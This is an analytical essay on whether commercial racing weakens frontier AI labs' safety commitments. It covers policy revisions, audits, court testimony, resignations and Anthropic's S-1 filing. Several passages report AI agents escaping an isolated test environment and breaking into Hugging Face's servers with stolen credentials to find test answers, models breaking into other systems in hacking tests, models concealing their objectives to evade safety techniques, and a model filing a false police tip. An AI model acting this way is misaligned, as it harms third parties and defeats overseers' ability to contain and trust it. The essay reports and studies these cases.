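Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

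In the policy, Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to PC Gamer, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company didn't feel it made sense "to make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

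Anthropic's policy still contains two promises to delay, both in an appendix. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their standard and wait until it can do so. Neither condition holds in late 2026, because several labs launch comparable models within weeks of each other and their safety work is uneven. In that situation, Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing".

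Both promises also apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress.

Google DeepMind took a similar position before Anthropic did. Since 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework* has presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers do something similar. The reasoning resembles Anthropic's, since safeguards at one company protect society much less if its competitors go without them. DeepMind's condition attracted less attention than Anthropic's. It was part of the framework's general approach and did not break a well-known promise.

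Meta has little need for a clause about rivals because its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 already depends on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. This test reflects the view that Meta should answer for the risk its own model adds. Once a competitor has released a model that offers the same help, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely. A competitor's release can therefore loosen Meta's rule immediately, without an announcement and perhaps without a decision by anyone at Meta.

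OpenAI's framework avoids this by comparing a model's help with the tools that people had in 2021. Anthropic's policy gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of the baseline for one of its weapons thresholds. A fixed year keeps the threshold from moving when competitors release new models, which probably matters more than most of the language about responsibility. Of the four approaches, OpenAI's is the easiest for outsiders to check, because the company has promised to admit when it lowers its safeguards.

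### Giving way or correcting a mistake

A lab may loosen a safety rule because of commercial pressure or because it found the rule unworkable. Anthropic's revision is the best case to examine because the company has published both its reasons and a long record of changes.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the revision, thinks making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. He wasn't at the company when it made those commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, relays this defence but considers whether Anthropic broke its word by abandoning a commitment not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Semafor reported that a board member described the change as no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison is unfortunate because Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast knowing he would later want them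 to let him go.

Anthropic's argument is stronger than this suggests, but it isn't conclusive. In Gan's economic model, it still helps somewhat if one lab pauses alone. But the model assumes that all labs are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument depends on its rivals being less careful. A lab that believes this about its rivals should be able to name them and explain why. It should also expect people to discount the claim, because every competing lab has a reason to believe the same about its own rivals.

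Several kinds of evidence could help separate the two explanations, including whether the old rule had already caused trouble. It apparently hadn't. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Changing the rule early could reflect foresight, or Anthropic could have been removing an obstacle before reaching it. In either case, Anthropic never found out what it would have had to give up to keep the promise.

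On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing one. Eight days later it launched Opus 4, the first model under that standard. Anthropic explained that the danger came more from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards than from a few employees stealing it. A lab would normally revise its rules before the first launch they apply to, so the timing alone is weak evidence of commercial pressure. The evidence would be stronger if Opus 4 could not have met the old standard, but Anthropic is much better placed to judge that than anyone else.

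The direction of the changes is more informative, because a company correcting honest mistakes should make some changes that are inconvenient for it. Anthropic has made a few. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a say over the company's board, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. In July it required itself to disclose when it has redacted one. But these changes concern reports and reviewers, and the revisions that affect whether Anthropic may train or release a model have mostly been convenient for the company.

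In the July 2026 revision, for example, Anthropic decided that its threshold for automated research would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress stayed level because other sources of progress were declining. The decision is defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch dramatic self-improvement. But it also makes the promises to delay less likely to ever apply, and Anthropic made it while Claude's estimated share of the company's research work was rising from 12% in May to 22% in July. If motivated reasoning were at work, it would produce this kind of sensible, convenient clarification.

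In a more encouraging case, a written rule seems to have slowed OpenAI down at a very competitive moment. If a model reaches the highest danger level, "Critical", the 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra might be at that level for hacking, and paused some of the work. On September 1 it confirmed the rating and described stronger safeguards, and it released the model two days later.

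Yet Astra also reached customers while part of OpenAI's rules for models like it was unfinished. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework in August when Astra got close. At the end of September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a way to codify its new training practices.

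A lab that dropped a safety promise only because its rivals wouldn't make the same one should readopt it as soon as an enforceable rule binds them all. That would be the best test of the lab's reasons, but it hasn't happened yet. By late November OpenAI was asking for something like this, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), which summarises a post by its leaders. They argued that a lab holding back alone can lose ground, and proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing agreed thresholds, which they didn't specify. A lab that was merely giving way to pressure can also ask for shared rules without giving anything up, as long as nobody is close to writing them. The two kinds of lab should respond differently once somebody proposes a specific threshold.

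### Who marks the promises?

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), outside researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises the companies had made to the American government since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was barely above half. Scores were lowest for protecting models against theft, where most companies got zero.

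These scores measure what companies disclose, so a company that guards its models well but says nothing about it gets a zero, and one that writes a good report about mediocre work does well. The scores are useful for catching a lab that didn't publish what it promised, but much less useful for finding out whether a lab rushed a release.

Grading labs by the promises they keep also rewards them for promising less. Anthropic says it will publicly grade its progress on the goals in its new safety roadmap, but it describes them as "not hard commitments", so it can miss one without breaking a promise. Its score could therefore rise after February 2026 even if its behaviour stayed the same. A fair comparison would also have to account for how hard the promises are to keep.

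Anthropic commissions a third party to check, about once a year, whether it has followed its main procedures. The check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the third party does not assess whether Anthropic's decisions were right. The policy's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports are better. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on work from Anthropic and similar companies. These rules address the weakness of the Chilean car inspectors fairly directly, although Anthropic still proposes the reviewers itself.

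Labs also choose which of their safety findings to make public. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay on LessWrong, collects accounts from current and former staff. Calvin French-Owen, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that the company leaves most of its safety work unpublished and should release more. But Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that it publishes most of its work on extinction risks. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance when he tried to publish research that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish work that identified a problem without offering a solution.

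The *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make Gemini look worse than its rivals. Two researchers at Anthropic described a more open policy, in which staff weigh how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. One of them said the policy was to publish safety work even if it hurt the company commercially, though not everything was published.

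Most unpublished safety research probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a good paper takes weeks, and a busy team would rather fix the next problem. Publishing some findings, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards, would help criminals. But *On closed-door AI safety research* also suggests that a lab may withhold a safety technique that works but costs too much, because publishing it would invite people to ask why the lab doesn't use it.

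Selective publication affects how a lab presents its safety work, even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a lab finds ten problems and solves four. If papers about solved problems get through review more easily, outsiders might read about the four solutions and only one of the unsolved problems, and conclude that the lab solves most of the problems it finds. A regulator could correct this by asking labs to list the safety studies they have started, as medical regulators do with drug trials, so that it is at least possible to see which studies went unpublished.

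### An accord with auditors and no brakes

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, comes closest to a common rule for American labs. Companies signed it with President Trump on September 29, 2026, the day OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and the day before Google announced Argon. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 3) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

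Auditors with access to internal records could answer some questions the frameworks leave open, such as how thorough the testing was and whether a lab changed a rule because a model was about to fail it. Nobody outside the labs can reliably check either of these today.

The accord sets no minimum testing period and no limit on how often a lab may release a model, so a lab that passes its audit can still launch the day before its rival. It also leaves out DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese labs. 新智元 counted at least 28 flagship models released by ten Chinese developers between January and September 22, so an American lab worried about being overtaken would still face many competitors outside the accord.

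Its design also shares the weakness of Chile's inspection stations, because the companies hire their own auditors. The government could at least stop a company from replacing an auditor who gives it a bad report. The deadline for hiring auditors is also awkward, because it falls a month before the standards are due.

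## Insider accounts and court records

Auditors have not yet had access to the labs, but journalists and courts have seen some of what happens inside them. Launch dates show what happened, such as two labs releasing models in the same week. An internal email or a witness can also show why, for example that a lab skipped a review to release its model first.

Insider accounts and court records vary in strength as evidence. An allegation in a lawsuit is a claim one side hopes to prove. Sworn testimony is stronger because lying carries a penalty, though an honest witness can still misremember. Documents written at the time can't be tailored to a later dispute, but litigants choose which ones the court sees. The strongest evidence is a finding by a judge or jury who have heard both sides. Neither of the two big cases of 2026, Musk's and California's against OpenAI, has produced a finding on whether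 commercial pressure made a frontier lab less safe.

### The chatbot rush, 2022–2024

Google's decisions about chatbots before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, allow a rough comparison. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Google engineers had built a capable chatbot years earlier and that executives had repeatedly refused to release it, partly because it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public less than four months after ChatGPT's launch. In April 2023, The New York Times reported that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop Bard's launch because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of the internal debates.

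The reviewers' objections make it hard to believe that Google's safety concerns just happened to be resolved in the same winter that ChatGPT took off. Google could also have had legitimate reasons to launch, since the technology had improved and ChatGPT had shown that the public would tolerate a chatbot's mistakes.

The Times quoted an internal Microsoft email in which Sam Schillace, a technology executive, called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He expected the company that launched first to win in the long run. Economists' race models depend on labs believing in this kind of first-mover advantage. The email is written evidence that an executive did, though one email isn't company policy. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and limited the length of conversations ten days later, after the chatbot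 had declared its love for a reporter.

The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 is weak evidence of rushed releases, although people often describe it as a fight between safety and money. The nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and he was back within five days. One of the complaints did concern a release, since the directors had not known about ChatGPT's launch beforehand, according to a letter from the consumer group Public Citizen. But WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the firing, concluded in March 2024 that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. OpenAI chose and paid the firm, which is a reason for some doubt, but the directors' later testimony was also mostly about honesty. The crisis does suggest that the board would have struggled to stop a rushed release, because it couldn't rely on what the chief executive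 told it.

The influence of money is easier to see in the staff's reaction. More than 750 employees threatened to resign and join Microsoft, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*. They were about to sell some of their shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Many presumably also liked Altman or thought the board had behaved badly.

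In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff had squeezed safety tests for GPT-4o, released that May, into one week to meet the launch date. One staff member said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said that it hadn't cut corners, but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control future superhuman AI, resigned within days of the launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) discusses this line alongside later resignations. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do.

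That same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had required other departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. For some, this was most of what they owned. Altman said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. OpenAI dropped the terms and released former staff from their promises. The threat alone could keep people quiet, so the small number of complaints before 2024 is poor evidence that there was little to complain about.

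Some of this has changed. Altman sat on the safety oversight committee that OpenAI set up in 2024, but he left that September, and the committee gained the power to delay a launch. California now protects lab employees who report catastrophic risks, and the same law made the labs' own safety commitments binding from January 2026. A month later, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its commitments with GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this. Unlike the argument over Bard's launch, this one concerned a published rule.

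### What witnesses said under oath in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, xAI. He sued Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they had abandoned the organization's charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. Several of OpenAI's former leaders testified under oath in the trial, which took place in Oakland in April and May 2026.

The testimony most relevant to release speed concerned GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced at its first developer conference in November 2023. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for the company's safety board to review a new model. When lawyers asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman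 Allegedly Lying to Her* cites the New Yorker's reporting that the model was GPT-4 Turbo.

Murati could testify to what Altman told her and to what the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, said when she checked with him, but not to what Altman believed. Altman may have misunderstood Kwon. Murati also has her own interests, since she gave the board material against Altman before it fired him and has since founded a rival AI company. But if her account is right, OpenAI's chief executive passed on false information that would have let a model skip its safety review shortly before a launch. Her account is closer to direct evidence of a lab failing its own stated standard than anything in the release calendar.

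Even so, Murati apparently made sure that the model went through the safety board, according to a summary by TokenFeed. Musk's lawyers presented the episode differently the next day. They asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer answered that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour, was giving an opinion about nonprofit boards based on the lawyers' assumption, so his answer isn't evidence that the model skipped its review.

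In an earlier case, a check seems to have failed. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that Microsoft used a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board had evaluated it, and that this was one of the red flags for OpenAI's directors in 2023. Microsoft had its own launch plans and a competitor to catch. A lab's internal review protects the public only if the companies that sell its models also have to wait for it.

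Other witnesses described a slower change. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024 on preparing for very powerful AI, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI closed both her team and Leike's in 2024 and offered the staff other jobs, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about. Her testimony shows that the company's priorities moved toward products, but not that OpenAI tested any particular product less, because a company can close a long-term research team while hiring more people to test its next model.

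Tasha McCauley, a former director, testified that she had joined the board believing that OpenAI's structure would help it "resist pressure from investors". She came to doubt that the nonprofit board was meaningfully overseeing the for-profit company. Altman argued that only a for-profit structure could raise the money that powerful AI required, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If he is right, a lab without investors to please would have fallen behind and had nothing important to release. That is a reason to accept commercial pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure has no effect on decisions.

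Asked whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk, Musk said it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI has the same problem, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. This deserves less weight than most admissions against a speaker's own company, because Musk needed the general claim for his case against OpenAI and could hardly exempt xAI. He also admitted that he didn't know what "safety cards" were, although xAI publishes them, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. That is stronger evidence of how closely xAI's owner follows its safety documents than of how well its staff test the models.

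The jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, so OpenAI won without a court clearing it of anything the witnesses had described. The judge had also told the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Neither side had to show the jury the company's full release history, so the trial produced a few vivid episodes but no way to tell how typical they were.

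### A resignation that colleagues endorsed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of research on training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Leike and others had given similar warnings to far fewer people, and the larger audience does not make Coxon's warning more credible.

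Coxon's claims were more limited than the headlines suggested. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because he thought pressure to race forces a company to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process". He was therefore accusing the labs of failing the common-rule standard. His account supports Anthropic on its own stated standard, although he spent four months in training research and may not have seen how the company decides on a launch.

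Coxon also said the pressure affects people's thinking. He described sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and about China, which can help justify pushing ahead. This is consistent with motivated reasoning. Anthropic cites fear of a less careful rival as its reason for no longer promising to pause alone, and staff who exaggerate that fear would find the argument more convincing than it is. But Coxon gave only his impression, with no example of a decision that the fear had changed.

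Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), responded to the resignation by writing that "Jacob is correct here" and that people at the company really do believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within ten years. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was "not clearly on track to", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger also said that the risk from current models is low, which most headlines omitted, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Anthropic had issued no corporate response by the following day.

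Hubinger's reply is good evidence that at least some senior staff privately believe what the company says in public, but much weaker evidence about release dates. If current models are low-risk, launching one a few weeks early does little direct harm, and the danger comes from what the revenue and research lead to next. A firm in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can hold Hubinger's beliefs and still keep racing.

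Some current employees also want a slower race. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Because the signers had not quit, the letter avoids the suspicion that only disaffected people complain. They risked little by signing, and companies in the lead might profit from a rule that slows everybody. Still, the letter is the best direct evidence that many insiders think the labs' shared pace is too fast, which is what a race to the bottom would produce.

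### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face that July. Both sides agree that OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents running on them escaped from an isolated test environment and got into Hugging Face's servers, using stolen passwords and a previously unknown security hole. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test.

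The dispute is about what OpenAI knew and why it went ahead. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It says the company ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", meaning it has reason to think they are true but hasn't yet proved them.

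The complaint objects that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. This is less serious than it sounds, because testers have to switch off a model's refusals to find out the worst it can do, and careful labs do this as well. It matters more whether the test was contained securely enough and whether anyone was monitoring it. The complaint's word "knowingly" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's explanation that it had underestimated the model. Notes written before July could show which is right, particularly any request for more monitoring that a manager turned down to save time.

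The allegation about safety framing is easier to check. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed about a third of them. Unfinished investigations, a decision to publish only the cases that affected outsiders, or fear of lawsuits could explain the gap without any concern for sales. The state says that OpenAI has refused to give details of the full set, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

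In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reported that OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab had identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. His first point has some support. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX that month, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a news report that an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. But a race would also produce a problem that all the labs share, so Pusateri's answer defends OpenAI's conduct relative to its rivals without showing that competition played no part.

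The suit is more relevant to the pace of development than to release speed, since the agents escaped before any customer had the model. The amount at stake is hard to estimate. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, or about four minutes of OpenAI's revenue. But courts can count violations in other ways, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, which could cost far more.

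Other states make similar claims about motive. Florida's suit, filed in June, alleges that OpenAI and Altman put "speed to market and commercial gain" ahead of users' safety, according to the Florida Attorney General. At least eight states have sued over harm from ChatGPT. Their complaints aren't independent evidence, because lawyers read each other's filings and would naturally accuse almost any company that has hurt someone of putting profit before safety.

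### Who speaks, and what it costs them

Staff who think a launch was handled well rarely say so publicly, but some favourable accounts exist. Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI on good terms, wrote in 2025 that safety got more attention there than outsiders might guess. He also wrote that his team had built Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks from the first lines of code to the launch. His essay shows that people inside a lab can experience great speed without thinking it reckless. Firm accounts of safety staff stopping a launch are scarcer. The clearest concern Google's refusals before ChatGPT, when Google had no rival chatbot to fear.

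Counting public complaints is a poor way to compare labs, because employees at some labs are less free to speak. Suppose two labs are the same size. At the first, 50 people think the company rushes its releases, and one in ten of them says so in public. At the second, 200 people think so, but only one in forty speaks up because the exit agreement is stricter. Outsiders hear five complaints about each lab. Comparisons over time have the same problem. For example, criticism of OpenAI may have grown after 2024 partly because former staff had become free to speak.

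Employees who stay at a lab have reasons to keep quiet even when no contract requires it. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that Joshua Achiam, who testified while still working at OpenAI, confirmed that his shares were worth more than $10 million. This doesn't make his testimony false, but an employee in his position would lose money by persuading the public that the company is unsafe, and the experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that such a stake could shape what he sincerely thinks.

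Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he had no stake in talking up its value. Giving up those shares is decent evidence that he meant what he said, though not that he was right, and he also gained an enormous audience. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly.

Litigants have the most obvious motives. OpenAI called Musk's suit an attempt to undermine a competitor, and an attorney general is a politician who needs voters' approval. Lawyers on both sides also choose exhibits for effect. The most famous exhibit from the Musk trial was a text Murati sent Altman during the 2023 crisis, "Sam this is very bad", which contains no information about how OpenAI tests its models.

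Most of this evidence concerns OpenAI, partly because Musk sued it. Courts have heard very little from inside Meta or the Chinese labs, so the thinner record on them doesn't show that they take more care. California's suit could add ordinary documents that are missing even for OpenAI, such as test schedules, requests for more time and the replies to them. The state says the company has so far answered its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

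## What labs tell investors about safety and speed

Most of what outsiders know about decisions inside OpenAI came out because somebody sued the company or quit. Anthropic published a long account of its own dangers because it had to file an S-1 before selling shares to the public. It filed the S-1 on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the sale. The S-1 contains the prospectus, the part that buyers receive.

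### Which statements the law makes credible

People who buy shares sold under an S-1 can sue if the filing contains a false statement about something important, or if it misleads by leaving out a fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, and so are its directors and the banks that sell the shares, unless they can show they checked carefully. A shareholder who sues over a blog post, by contrast, generally has to prove the company lied or was reckless. The threat of lawsuits matters more than official review. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the contents.

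Because of this liability, lawyers list every risk they can think of. Nobody sues a company for warning of a disaster that never happens, and courts are more forgiving of an optimistic forecast if specific warnings accompany it. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of how likely the company thinks the danger is.

Admissions about the past are much more informative than warnings about what might happen. Facebook once warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning. Anthropic avoided this mistake. It wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

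Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). One model found a password, gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and got into somebody's personal information. A company trying to sell shares has no reason to invent this. Anthropic also said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their tasks, but this reassurance deserves less weight because it depends on how hard the company looked.

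Statements of opinion get partial legal protection. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it believes AI will transform the economy more than electricity or the internet did. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an opinion that turns out wrong isn't a false statement if the company really held it and didn't hide facts that undercut it. This gives executives a reason not to state beliefs they don't hold, but it doesn't stop them from sincerely stating a convenient forecast they have talked themselves into.

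Vague claims about safety may attract a cautious bank, but they carry almost no legal risk because they are too general for a shareholder to prove false. For example, Anthropic says on the cover of its S-1 that its corporate structure is consistent with its commitment to safety, and at the foot of the web page announcing the filing it advertises products "that put safety at the frontier" (Anthropic, 2026).

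### What Anthropic told buyers

Risk warnings take up a little under a third of Anthropic's S-1 filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, counted about 94 pages of them out of roughly 300. By word count, the share is 29%, or 69,800 of 240,000 words. Mills compared the 69,800 words with 50,400 words of risk warnings from the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 from Meta when it went public.

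Length is a poor measure of concern about AI, though. Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026) counted just nine safety clauses, six of them about AI itself. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, models that act on their own and AI that improves AI. Many of the other pages deal with ordinary business problems, such as computing contracts and competitors.

Anthropic wrote indirectly about extinction, saying that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It was more direct about smaller dangers, writing that its best models have already shown abilities that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It also wrote that its models have got better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure whether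 they are safe "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident.

Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models. It warned that their capabilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Critics of the labs have argued this for years, but Anthropic's lawyers could also include such a warning about the future without any downside to the company.

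The accounts are better evidence of pressure to hurry. In an amended version filed on November 2, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, and Anthropic can't postpone those payments if it postpones a launch. Its customers can cut their usage quickly, and Huxiu put the share of 2025 revenue that depended on usage at 83%.

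Still, Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash in the middle of the year, so it could afford a slow quarter. In the third quarter, it chose to spend $5 billion on computing power rented at short notice, which cost significantly more than similar capacity under its long contracts. This spending was the main reason for an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic will evidently pay a premium to get computing power sooner, although it may have used some of that power to serve existing customers instead of building new models.

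The amendment also added a sentence about AI speeding up Anthropic's own research, in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety framework's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. This deserves more attention than the passage on extinction because it refers to a specific rule and an internal estimate, and crossing the threshold would trigger extra safety requirements. In July, Anthropic had clarified the threshold in a way that made it harder to cross. If the aim was to keep the rule from ever applying, the clarification gained little time.

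Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest case of the company losing business over a principle. Nolan reported that Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Pentagon later labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warned that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however it ends, and could lead other customers to delay buying or go elsewhere. It had already lost business when it wrote this, so the episode is good evidence that it will sometimes give up revenue. But the refusal concerned how customers use a model, so it provides little evidence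 about whether Anthropic would delay releasing one.

Even an honest prospectus leaves out most harm to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, pointed out that the filing covers harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI, and none of workers losing their skills. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, wants the company to publish a second document about the risks to everyone else. He has an interest in this because he runs a register of such harms, but his criticism is fair. In the worked game with two labs, damage to people who never used the model didn't change either lab's profit. Such damage wouldn't belong in the labs' prospectuses either, unless those people could sue or persuade a government to act.

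### The same subjects in public

In June 2026, days after Anthropic confidentially submitted its first paperwork to sell shares, it suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Its conditions were that its global peers agree and that somebody can enforce the agreement. Mowshowitz found much the same position in the company's S-1. The table compares the S-1 with what the company and its staff have said elsewhere.

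| Subject | In the S-1 | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | People inside and outside the company have raised concerns | Amodei has put the chance at 10–25% |
| Whether safety work keeps up | Capabilities may outrun safety measures | Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe |
| AI doing AI research | Anthropic may "imminently" meet its own threshold | Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development in August |
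| Slowing down | Only with the rest of the industry, in Mowshowitz's reading | Possibly useful if peers agree and somebody can enforce it |
| The Pentagon dispute | It could harm the company's reputation and sales | Anthropic refused the government's terms and went to court |

The two columns match on slowing down, so Anthropic is unlikely to have been telling the public one thing and investors another. But a lab that proposes a joint slowdown, or calls for shared rules as OpenAI did, gives up nothing until rivals accept.

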